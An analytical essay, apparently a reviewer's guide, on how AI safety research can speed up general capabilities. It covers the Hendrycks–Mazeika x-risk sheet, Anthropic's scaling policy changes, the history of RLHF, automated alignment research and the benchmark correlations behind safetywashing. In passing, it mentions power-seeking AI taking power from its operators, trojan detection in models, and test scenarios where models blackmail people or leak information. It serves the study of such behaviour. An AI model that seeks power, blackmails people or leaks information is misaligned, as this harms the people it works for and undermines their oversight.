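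The sheet for *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* has a tick for a trade-off that is harder to measure. Hendrycks and Mazeika reason that reducing an AI system's tendency to seek power makes it less useful, just as an employee without ambition may be less desirable for some jobs. The paper itself proves theorems and gives developers nothing to adopt, so the tick concerns the methods that might follow from it. That reading is fair because the question covers work "towards" an approach, but two authors could answer differently depending on how far ahead they look.

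Hendrycks and Mazeika add that power-seeking AI may destroy economic value in the long run by taking power from the people who operate it. This is a good reason for society to want the safer system, but a weaker one for any single company, which would gain the extra usefulness now and share the later loss with everyone else. They seem aware of this, because they also cite the unilateralist's curse, in which many actors can each take a risky step alone, so the most optimistic one decides for all of them. They propose a safety culture that takes long-term concerns seriously. Their explanation of item 8 points to regulation, which seems the stronger answer, since a careful culture at one company would not bind its competitors.

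### Anthropic's change of policy in 2026

Anthropic has since provided a real test of the reasoning behind item 8. In September 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the policy, the company would introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached certain levels of dangerous ability, and would pause development and release if it could not do so in time. Pausing is about as costly as a safety measure can be for a company whose competitors keep developing and releasing models.

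Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic explained that the total risk depends on what every developer does, and that if one paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

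Anthropic kept the measures it could afford. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had put its third level of safeguards in place alone and "at reasonable costs". The company will keep these safeguards, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. Protection against states that might steal a model became a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also cited a report from the research organisation RAND, which judged the next security level to be currently impossible.

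This fits what Hendrycks and Mazeika would predict, but the change was smaller than it first appeared. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, from the second version on, the policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level of danger without equivalent ones. Anthropic also did not weaken any safeguard already in place. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the day of the change, concedes that it had been easy to think the policy was a binding promise.

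The starting point changed most. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to begin from strong safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not keep up. Now it begins from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. With a clear lead in highly capable models, Anthropic promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If a competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

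Williams and Freund also describe a problem that item 8 leaves out. Under the old policy, reaching a danger threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. Competitive pressure can therefore distort how danger is measured, as well as whether a method is adopted. A reviewer judging a safety test should ask what the developer would lose if a model failed it.

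In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he announced in the essay that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen safeguards. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

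So a leading company did voluntarily make a real sacrifice, nine months after it had stopped promising to. But the training delay was short, smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei wrote that voluntary steps would not be enough without a law. This suggests treating a tick in item 8 as a warning that adoption will be partial and easy to reverse, not as proof that nobody will adopt the method.

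In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also describes how a burdensome practice can help a company by attracting recruits. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. Thezvi calls this a cool dynamic but worries that candidates may name a practice merely to show that they fit in. The claim also comes from the company that benefits from it. This effect would work best for practices that recruits can see and competitors can easily copy.

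### The adoption dilemma

If a safety method costs capability, developers may not use it. If it adds capability, as RLHF does, they will use it gladly, and the gain spills over into AI in general. A simple model of a developer's choice makes the dilemma explicit. Leaving out public-spirited motives, the developer adopts a method when

v × Δc + m > k

where Δc is the change in general capabilities, v is what a unit of capability is worth to the company, m is what the company itself gains from being safer, and k is the cost of running the method. The benefit to the rest of the world does not appear. A method with a large positive Δc passes even if m is zero. A method with a negative Δc passes only if m is big enough to cover both the running cost and the lost capability.

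There are also three ways out of the dilemma in this model. Researchers can lower k, as they are trying to do for adversarial training. Governments can raise m by penalising companies that skip a safeguard, and a rule that binds every competitor also makes lost capability less damaging, because nobody falls behind. Or researchers can choose methods that the dilemma doesn't cover, those with a Δc near zero and a low k. Anthropic's filters against weapons misuse seem to belong here. They screen an AI model's inputs and outputs without making it more intelligent, and Anthropic reports that some other companies have adopted similar ones. They also protect a company from a scandal, so m is probably high.

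To find out where a research line falls, a reviewer can start by asking whether a developer with no interest in safety would still want the method. For RLHF the answer is yes, so the reviewer should concentrate on items 11 to 14. The case for a safety researcher to do the work is also weaker if a company would pay for it anyway. For adversarial training of image classifiers the answer is mostly no, so the reviewer should ask who would require it or pay for it.

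The answer can depend on the kind of model. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge under item 10 that other researchers found adversarial training to improve the overall performance of pretrained language models, whereas it reduces the accuracy of image classifiers. They describe the gain as a one-off with limited potential and leave the spillover boxes empty because the gain was not part of the paper. That is defensible for a single paper, but a reviewer of the whole research line should count both effects.

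Work to make a safety method more efficient needs the same care. To run the *Jiminy Cricket* experiments in a reasonable time, the researchers modified a widely used software library to generate text from the language model GPT-2 more efficiently. Anyone could use that speed-up for any purpose. Hendrycks and Mazeika judged its effect to be low because other tools already offered similar gains. Without those tools, reducing k for one safety method would have reduced it for capabilities research too. Speed-ups that apply only to the safety method, such as a shorter search in adversarial training, do not raise this problem.

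Finally, the reviewer should check that the assumed level of adoption is the same throughout. Arguing under item 1 that a method could protect most future systems is inconsistent with arguing under item 10 that its effect on capabilities will be small because few people will use it. If wide use is realistic, estimates of both the safety benefit and the spillover should reflect it.

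## The questions that look for spillover into general capabilities

Items 9 to 14 of the x-risk sheet cover gains in general capabilities as a side effect of the work. Authors answer items 9 and 10 in prose and tick items 11 to 14 where they apply. A tick in any of these four boxes weakens the claim that the work improves the safety–capabilities balance, though Hendrycks and Mazeika treat none of them as decisive.

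### The written case for and against

For item 9, Overview, authors explain why their work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that the simplest way is to argue that the work improves safety and has no appreciable capabilities externality. Some of their sample answers are easier to check than others. For adversarial training, they cite a measurable loss of accuracy on ordinary images. For *Neural Cleanse*, the trojan detector, they argue that the method is so specific to reconstructing triggers that it is unlikely to help with anything else. For the theoretical paper on power-seeking, they state that there is no externality. That is probably right for a theorem about idealised agents, but the same statement in an experimental paper would give a reviewer nothing to check.

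Even a true answer to item 9 may not settle the matter. *A note about differential technological development* objects to defending research on the ground that it advances alignment more than capabilities. It argues that serial time, the calendar years in which one step of research has to follow another, is scarce, and that extra people can't replace those years if advanced AI arrives sooner. On this argument, a project could help alignment more than capabilities and still do harm overall.

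For item 10, Red Teaming, authors name a way their work could hasten general capabilities or the onset of existential risks, and the "or" lets them answer only the easier half. In the *Neural Cleanse* sheet, Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that reliable trojan detection could lead militaries to trust AI more, which would make AI weapons more likely. Under item 15, they reply that militaries would have strong incentives to build such weapons anyway, and that better detection also makes it harder for attackers to steer an AI system. This is a serious answer about risk, but it doesn't address capabilities. Reviewers should expect an answer to both halves, as in the outlier exposure sheet, where Hendrycks and Mazeika mention both totalitarian governments using anomaly detectors and the possibility that models would learn more efficiently.

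### The four boxes

Authors tick item 11, General Tasks, if the work makes progress on tasks that capabilities researchers usually study. Typical examples are scoring points in Atari video games and classifying the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Because the item refers to tasks people have already studied, it can miss a skill that nobody has worked on yet.

Using the same kind of task as capabilities research is not enough for a tick. The *Jiminy Cricket* games overlap with Jericho, an existing suite of text games for AI agents, and Hendrycks and Mazeika defend the new suite by pointing to this overlap. Capabilities researchers already had most of the games, so *Jiminy Cricket* mainly added moral labels. This defence would not cover a safety dataset of thousands of new, difficult problems, since anyone could train on them.

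Item 12, General Goals, is the broadest question on the sheet. Authors tick it if the work improves, or facilitates research towards, any of 19 listed goals "or similar capabilities". The list mixes several kinds of goal:

- Reasoning, planning and general prediction concern how intelligent a model is.
- Efficiency, scalability and data compression concern what a given level of ability costs.
- Helpfulness, informativeness and executing clear instructions concern how much use people get from the ability a model already has.
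- Internet access, open-ended goals and recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI) concern what a model can do without people.

A tick beside instruction following looks the same as one beside recursive self-improvement, although most people who worry about existential risk would find the second far more alarming.

Taken literally, item 12 applies to almost any work on language models. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests more precisely also reduces needless refusals, which makes the model more helpful. Testing whether agents deceive people requires a setting in which agents plan, and other researchers can train agents there. Yet Hendrycks and Mazeika leave item 12 unticked on all five sample sheets. In the *Jiminy Cricket* sheet, they write under item 10 that their faster software contributes to general capabilities research, but leave item 12 unticked because the marginal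 effect was low. They seem to tick it only for an appreciable effect, which is a stricter standard than the wording. Two teams with equal spillover could therefore answer differently, so ticks on this item aren't a reliable way to compare papers.

A tick becomes informative when the authors also state which goal the work helps, how the gain would reach other systems, and how it compares with what developers already have. Suppose one project makes a small model follow instructions better with a technique that companies already use, and another cuts the cost of training models to reason. Both get a tick, but only the reasoning project should worry a reviewer much. Measuring the size of the gain takes experiments.

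Authors tick item 13, Correlation With General Aptitude, if general cognitive ability or educational attainment is known to strongly predict how good people are at the skill. Mathematics would get a tick, though kindness presumably would not. Hendrycks and Mazeika define general cognitive ability as the ability to solve arbitrary abstract problems that need no expertise, and educational attainment as the highest level of education a person has completed. People are the general intelligences that researchers can already study, so if more intelligent people are better at a skill, improving an AI system at it may amount to making the system more intelligent.

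The word "known" limits the item, because for many skills nobody has done the study, so an empty box may only mean that the authors found no evidence. In a post in the *Pragmatic AI Safety* series, Hendrycks suggests that philosophical reasoning and raw intelligence seem separate, since highly educated people with high IQs are not especially good at reasoning about fuzzy abstract questions. That is an impression, and a reviewer could ask for data. Skills that go together in people also may not go together in AI. Early language models could recall facts like a well-read adult but failed at puzzles that children solve.

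Hendrycks and Mazeika explain their tick for outlier exposure on item 13 by writing that people differ in how well they spot anomalies, which is relevant. They add that AI detectors could surpass people in quality and scale, but that answers item 6, on whether a machine could do much better than a person. Neither sentence is about whether intelligence predicts the skill, which is what item 13 covers.

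Authors tick item 14, Safety via Capabilities, if their work improves safety alongside, or as a result of, progress in other capabilities or in the study of AI. For example, pretraining a model on a large general dataset makes it both more accurate and more robust, as Hendrycks and Mazeika reported with a colleague in 2019. Similarly, an agent with a better model of the world may cause less unintended damage, and one that plans over a longer period may avoid irreversible actions. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider this approach unnecessary because safety researchers already have plenty to work on.

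The phrase "the study of AI" would make item 14 cover most safety research, including the paper on power-seeking, for which they leave the box empty. A narrower test is whether the safety gain would remain if the model had not also become more capable. A trojan detector would keep all of its safety gain, but pretraining would probably lose most of it.

### Splitting a mixed goal

Some goals include both safety and general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide such goals into parts and choose the parts with the least spillover. Their main example is truthfulness, where they count accuracy as a general capability and calibration and honesty as safety goals.

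Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 600 right. One reports 90 per cent confidence in every answer, and the other reports 60 per cent. Both know the same amount, but the second is better calibrated because its confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers can therefore improve calibration without teaching the model anything new about the world. Honesty is different from both knowledge and calibration, since a model can be honest but mistaken, or may know the right answer and give another.

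A project on truthfulness should therefore report the three separately. If the benchmark counts only correct answers, a larger model will score better without becoming more honest, and the reviewer can't tell which part improved.

Dividing a goal reduces the spillover but does not always remove it, so item 12 may still need a tick. Hendrycks warns that lie detection could uncover knowledge hidden in a model, which might let people draw more advanced abilities out of it. He suggests techniques that focus on the model's concept of truth instead of querying its knowledge. Calibration has a similar spillover, because an agent that knows when it is unsure can decide when to look something up or ask for help, and so plans better.

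Hendrycks applies the same approach to human values. He recommends modelling lasting values such as wellbeing and impartiality instead of task preferences, such as which book summaries people like. Some moral theories judge actions by their consequences, so a system that applies them has to predict those consequences. He advises using the predictive ability that models already have, and not building better predictors for the sake of ethics. A reviewer can ask whether any safety project that relies on prediction does the same.

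### How a gain spreads

A gain can spread in several ways, such as when a method moves from one kind of model to another. Adversarial training makes image classifiers less accurate, but it improved pretrained language models. Because a word can't be changed slightly, the researchers who applied the method to language models altered the numbers that represent words inside the network. A likely reason for the improvement is that these variations keep a model from fitting a small training set too closely.

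Tools can spread in the same way. The *Jiminy Cricket* researchers wrote faster text generation code for the Hugging Face Transformers library. The code was not specific to morality in games, so it could help any user of the library. Reviewers who consider only a paper's main idea would miss this, so they should also look at the published code.

Outlier exposure might spill over into active learning, a neighbouring field in which a model picks the examples that people should label next. Many active learning methods pick the examples the model is least certain about, and anomaly detectors also produce uncertainty scores. Better scores could let models learn from less data, which is a general capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika leave item 12 empty because there had been little crossover between the fields and because uncertainty-based active learning was not very powerful. They also note that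 anomaly detection deals with surprises nobody foresaw, while active learning deals with gaps researchers already know of. They accept that a breakthrough in active learning would change their answer, so later reviewers can check whether one has occurred.

A finding can contribute to general capabilities even if no code is shared. In 2022, Anthropic researchers studying how language models work, partly for safety, described induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. Later that year, the designers of H3, an alternative to the transformer, used simple recall tasks based on that research to find what their kind of model lacked, then changed the design until it could do the tasks. Transformers remained dominant, so the practical effect was probably small. Still, research on why a network succeeds is more useful for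 designing architectures than research on why it deceives people.

### Automated alignment research

In automated alignment research, the spillover comes from the skills of the AI doing the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten known failures, such as deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

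For each failure, some agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote it up, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, received a score and shared the result with the rest. For each benchmark the score was

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

which is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. A method that failed to improve one of them got zero overall.

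For all ten failures, the best methods also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. On the seven failures for which experienced researchers submitted ideas, the best automated method beat the best human one. The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

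Little in this loop is specific to safety except the benchmarks. If a mathematics test replaced the deception test, the same agents could search for ways to make a model better at mathematics. Chen and colleagues also tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following, and rejected a method if the trained model's 95 per cent confidence interval on any of these tests fell entirely below the original model's. That protects users from a less capable model but doesn't detect a capabilities externality, since a method that raised all three scores would pass.

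Anthropic also tried the approach on a much stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on it for 60 hours and closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The best method used just over 2,000 training examples, and Anthropic estimated that it was about 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure. Anthropic released the software that runs the agents, so other groups can use it for any purpose.

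The main defence is that if companies are automating capabilities research anyway, automating safety research too may restore some balance. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) starts from the fact that leading models already help build their successors, and asks whether they can help alignment researchers as much. This defence is convincing for work inside a company that already has such agents, but weaker for the released software, which may reach groups that don't have them.

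Automation may also speed up capabilities research more than the parts of alignment research that most need help. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are fuzzy and hard to supervise, so automated work on them could contain errors that neither people nor AI notice. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks partly to avoid this problem, and another version of their report has the narrower title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Capabilities research has many benchmarks, so it could gain more from automation if agents work best on tasks that can be scored.

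### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF is the case with the longest record. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano dates his first post on the idea to 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to train a model towards actions that people rated highly. He expected problems, because people can't always judge consequences and a system might behave well until a treacherous turn. But most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in the deeper problems. He worked on RLHF to overcome that objection and make work on those problems possible.

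At OpenAI in 2017, Christiano considered using simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use feedback from real people. An early attempt with language models did not look promising enough to scale up. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving started a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019 and had to build much of the infrastructure for working with large models. Christiano later took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for products, and Ryan Lowe came to lead the effort to put it into them. Christiano left at the start of 2021. Together these steps turned a safety experiment into part of a product, though none of them looks like a decision to speed up AI.

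It is still hard to say how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT. The closest comparison is between OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which was fine-tuned on the outputs human reviewers rated highest, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with reinforcement learning against a model of human preferences. Christiano judged the difference between them real but modest. He credited ChatGPT's success mainly to its conversational design, easy public access and a public that had not noticed how good language models had become. In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one user replied that text-davinci-002 had been unimpressive in conversation and that ChatGPT was plainly better at release. Others pointed out that the two models might also have differed in their data or other training methods. Human ratings also shaped text-davinci-002, so the comparison can't show how much human feedback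 as a whole contributed.

The commenter who had estimated $10 billion of extra investment later offered Microsoft's Bing chatbot as evidence. The chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, became notorious in February 2023 for hostile replies. The commenter thought Microsoft had used the next best technique instead of RLHF and ended up with a product that was not economically viable. That would mean RLHF had mattered a great deal, but the commenter was an outsider guessing at how the chatbot was trained.

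They also disagreed about who else would have built it. The commenter argued that Anthropic was the only other capabilities laboratory to have set up RLHF by then, and that its staff largely came from the same group. Christiano answered that the ChatGPT team under John Schulman would have done this or something equally good. The commenter replied that Schulman had safety motives too, and asked for examples from organisations with no link to Christiano. Asking for such independent examples is a useful test of any claim that someone else would have done the work.

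The estimates of the speed-up cover different things, which makes the dispute look wider than it is. Christiano guessed that his own work from 2017 to 2020 sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent, and 0.3 per cent of four years is about four days. The estimate of one to four weeks was for the release of ChatGPT, which the commenter in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* put at 8 to 16 weeks. The commenter worried even more that ChatGPT would draw Google and Microsoft into a race and make regulation harder.

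Christiano also argued that holding RLHF back would have created an overhang, with people underestimating AI for longer and progress then jumping. In its reply, *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the AI safety company Conjecture rejects both this argument and the claim that capabilities work matters little if others would soon do the same. It contends that the harms are greater than they appear and that a plausible argument is not enough to justify advancing capabilities. Christiano conceded that he had expected the more ambitious methods that build on RLHF to start working with mid-sized versions of GPT-3, and that he was wrong by about a factor of 100 in model size. Researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime.

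### What the questions would have caught in advance

Hendrycks and Mazeika published the sheet in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, and had already named preference training of language models as a source of spillover. So the questions worked for RLHF. The table also shows how a careful reviewer might have judged the other cases before the spillover was known.

| Case | Most useful question | What it would have left open |
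|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Item 10, if the reviewer thinks of other kinds of model | Whether a loss on images would become a gain on text |
| *Jiminy Cricket* | Item 12, because of "efficiency" | How many similar speed-ups already existed |
| Outlier exposure | Item 10 | Whether active learning would become powerful |
| Induction heads | Item 14, because of "the study of AI" | Whether anyone would use the finding in a new design |
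| Automated alignment researchers | Item 12, because of "researching" and "recursive self-improvement" | How far companies had already automated such work |
| RLHF | Items 11, 12 and 14 | How popular a chatbot would be |

The earliest RLHF experiments, in 2017, used Atari games and simulated robots, which are standard capabilities tasks, so the researchers would have had to tick item 11 even then. "Helpfulness" and "executing clear instructions" became relevant only when the team moved to language models. Adversarial training also changed when researchers applied it to text. An answer that is right for the first paper can be wrong for the same line of research a few years later, so authors should answer items 10 to 14 again whenever the work moves to a new kind of model or into a product.

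## Measuring the spillover

A tick on the x-risk sheet shows that researchers expect some spillover, but not how much. To measure it, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers first test how much their method improves a safety metric, such as accuracy on images that an attacker has altered. They then measure its effect on scores that usually rise with general capabilities, such as points in Atari games or accuracy on ImageNet. This lets them judge whether safety improved more than they would expect from the capability gain alone. More cautious researchers can also check that general capabilities hardly changed.

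Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate this by plotting image classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet against their ability to detect anomalies. A common measure of anomaly detection is the AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random anomalous input as more unusual than a random ordinary one. Guessing scores 50 per cent and a perfect detector scores 100 per cent.

More accurate classifiers tend to detect anomalies better, so the points form a rising trend. A method that mainly improves accuracy only moves a model along this trend, while one designed for anomaly detection can lift a model above it with little change in accuracy. Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that the second kind of method can improve the safety–capabilities balance.

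### Calculating excess safety

Hendrycks and Mazeika don't give a formula, but the comparison is easy to write as one:

Excess safety = Δs − b × Δc

As before, Δs is the change in the safety score and Δc is the change in general capabilities. The slope b is how many points the safety score usually rises, across existing models, for each extra point of capability. So b × Δc is the safety gain that the extra capability would normally bring. It is in safety points, so it can be subtracted from Δs.

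Here are two methods with invented numbers and an invented slope of 0.6.

| Invented method | Δs | Δc | Expected gain (0.6 × Δc) | Excess safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8 | 2 | 1.2 | 6.8 |
| Two | 8 | 12 | 7.2 | 0.8 |

The two methods have the same Δs, but nearly all of method two's gain is what a more capable model would have achieved anyway.

The slope b is an estimate, so the reviewer should check how much the results depend on it. If b were 0.5, method two's excess would be 2.0, and if b were 0.7, it would be −0.4. Method one's excess would stay between 6.6 and 7.0. Existing models also scatter around the trend. If they typically lie three points above or below it, an excess of 0.8 could easily be chance.

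A method can have both a large excess and a large externality. Suppose a third method gives Δs = 20 and Δc = 12. Its excess is 12.8, the highest of the three, but it adds as much general capability as method two. A reviewer who mainly worries that advanced AI will arrive too soon should care more about Δc than about the excess, so authors should report both.

### Turning many benchmarks into one score

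Accuracy on ImageNet is a reasonable stand-in for an image classifier's general capability. But language models do many things, and a model may be unusually good or bad at any one test, so researchers combine several benchmarks into a capability score. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this in *Safetywashing* to check whether popular safety tests measure anything other than capability.

They began with a grid of results, one row per model and one column per benchmark. The 12 benchmarks included common-sense questions, school mathematics and medical exam questions. They rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate. Then they applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the models differ most. If models that are good at mathematics are usually good at reading too, a graph of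 the two scores will form a long diagonal cloud, and the first principal component runs along its length. A model's capability score is its position in that direction:

Capability score of model i = Σ wⱼ × zᵢⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the rescaled result of model i on benchmark j, and wⱼ is the weight that the analysis assigns to that benchmark.

This single number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation among 26 chat models, which developers had trained further to hold conversations and follow instructions, and about 78 per cent among 27 base models without that training. The chat model Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and the smallest Qwen model scored −7.56. Zero is the average of the sample, so these scores would shift if the researchers added other models.

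The score can also miss gains in abilities that its benchmarks don't test. All 12 are question-and-answer or text-prediction tests, and none involves an agent using tools over many steps. A method that made models much better at planning as agents might barely change the score, and a reviewer could wrongly conclude that Δc was zero. The benchmarks for Δc need to test the abilities that the research line is most likely to improve.

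To compare the capability score with each safety test, Ren and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two rankings of five models differ only because two neighbours have swapped places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. Because ρ uses only ranks, it shows how consistently two scores rise together but not how steeply. A reviewer still has to fit a line to the scores themselves to get b.

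### What the 2024 comparison found

Ren and colleagues used two reference points to judge whether a correlation was high. The mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same skills, have a correlation of 0.82. The capability benchmarks in their own study had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. They treated anything below 0.4 as low. The table shows some of their results for chat models, with every test scored so that higher means safer.

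| Safety test | What a high score means | ρ with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists jailbreak prompts written by people | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
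| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capabilities. A company could raise these scores by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. As a check that did not depend on their choice of capability benchmarks, they also compared the safety scores with the estimated amount of computing used to train each model. The pattern was similar, with a correlation of 0.83 for TruthfulQA.

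The correlations were hard to predict from a benchmark's description. ANLI and the jailbreak tests are both meant to measure how well language models withstand adversaries. ANLI, a set of language puzzles that people wrote to fool older models, had a correlation of 0.82 with capability, while the jailbreak tests had negative correlations. ANLI may once have measured something separate that later models learned to handle. AdvGLUE adds typos and other deliberate disruptions to existing language tasks, but these hardly changed the correlation, which was 0.66, compared with 0.62 for the original tasks.

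Scores on tests of moral knowledge tended to rise with general capability, while those on tests of a model's behavioral tendencies did not. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction but warn against relying on it without measuring the correlation for each test.

A strong negative correlation means that models get worse on the safety test as they become more capable. Because b is then negative, a method that raises capabilities can have a positive excess without improving the safety score. For example, if b were −0.5, a method with Δs = 0 and Δc = 10 would have an excess of 5. That describes the safety metric fairly, since the model would otherwise have got worse, but the method still made the model considerably more capable. The negative correlation was almost inevitable for WMDP, because the test counts correct answers about dangerous science as unsafe and more capable models know more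 science.

The exact numbers in *Safetywashing* are now mainly of historical interest, because its models, such as Llama 3, date from 2024 or earlier. The sample also included derivatives of other models, which are not independent evidence. *Safetywashing* leaves out trojans, anomaly detection and transparency, which had no well-established benchmarks. Hendrycks had helped write several of the benchmarks, including ETHICS, so he was partly judging his own work. But the high correlation for ETHICS was unflattering, which makes favouritism an unlikely explanation of the results.

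### When the scoring rule contains capability

Two ways of scoring the same answers can give opposite impressions. Ren and colleagues demonstrate this with calibration, for which many researchers use the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and what turned out to be true. For a model that gives the same confidence to every answer, and counting each answer as right or wrong, it splits into two parts:

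Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The first part is the calibration error. The second, called refinement, depends only on how often the model is right. The example below adds a third model, which got 900 of 1,000 questions right, to the earlier two, which each got 600 right. Lower scores are better.

| Invented model | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
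|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Well calibrated | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| More accurate | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The third model gets the best Brier score even though the well-calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy more closely. Across real language models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with Brier scores but only 0.20 with calibration error. For image classifiers, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.15. The Brier score is also the usual measure for AI forecasting systems, so the same problem arises there.

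Comparing two calibration methods on one fixed model avoids much of the problem, because accuracy hardly changes. But Ren and colleagues doubt that people will follow such rules once a benchmark becomes popular. For example, Google DeepMind reported results on part of BBQ, a test of social bias, as evidence of safety, although scores on that part had a correlation of 0.77 with capability. The passages in that part contain the answer, and BBQ included them only for comparison with the ambiguous questions that test for bias. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a metric that excludes capability by design, and reporting the correlation with capability for every new safety test.

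### What the 2026 studies add

Two studies from 2026 re-examined these relationships with newer models, and both make a single value of b harder to trust.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied models from 2024 and 2025, including their behaviour as agents. They measured capability as the average of two rescaled scores, for general knowledge (MMLU) and graduate-level science (GPQA). In one test, models made 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Across 21 models, the correlation between capability and safe behaviour was about −0.45, which suggests that more capable models behave worse. Adding 19 models weakened the correlation to about −0.16, and among those 19 alone it was +0.07.

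The data don't establish that the link between capability and misbehaviour had weakened, because the 95 per cent interval for the change, −0.25 to +0.78, includes zero. Before collecting the last models, Wang and colleagues correctly predicted that the combined value would fall between −0.20 and +0.25, but wrongly predicted that its interval would exclude the original figure. The result does undermine any review that had treated −0.45 as settled.

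A model's developer seemed to matter more than its capability. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that roughly 0.34 of the variation in the models' ranks on the blackmail and leaking test was associated with their developers, and 0.57 on resisting jailbreaks. Squaring the correlation of −0.16 gives a comparable figure for capability of about 0.03. The comparison is approximate because the developer figures cover just the seven companies with at least three models each. It also doesn't identify a cause, and the two knowledge tests may have missed the abilities that matter to an agent.

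The excess safety formula will understate what a new safety method adds if one company makes the most capable models and also puts the most effort into safety training. The slope across all models, b, will be too high because some of the gains that appear to come from capability came from the company's safety work. A reviewer can compare models from the same developer instead, though few developers have enough models for a reliable slope. Wang and colleagues could do this for six developers, and the correlations within them differed in sign and averaged near zero.

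Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran a broader comparison of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, refusal or bias. If two tests measure the same thing, they should rank models in a similar order. Capability tests mostly did. Reasoning tests correlated with knowledge tests about as well as with each other, which supports combining them into one score. Safety tests with the same label often ranked models quite differently, with some correlations near or below zero.

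Desai and colleagues don't conclude from this that the safety tests are bad. Safety depends on the task, the user and the standard that people apply, so two sound tests of "bias" may measure different things. Whether or not the tests are sound, a research line can improve one safety score and leave others with the same label unchanged, so a reviewer needs Δs for several tests or a precise account of which behaviour the researchers meant to improve.

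They also tested whether some benchmarks were mislabeled. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. When companies publish results for new models, BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias they include.

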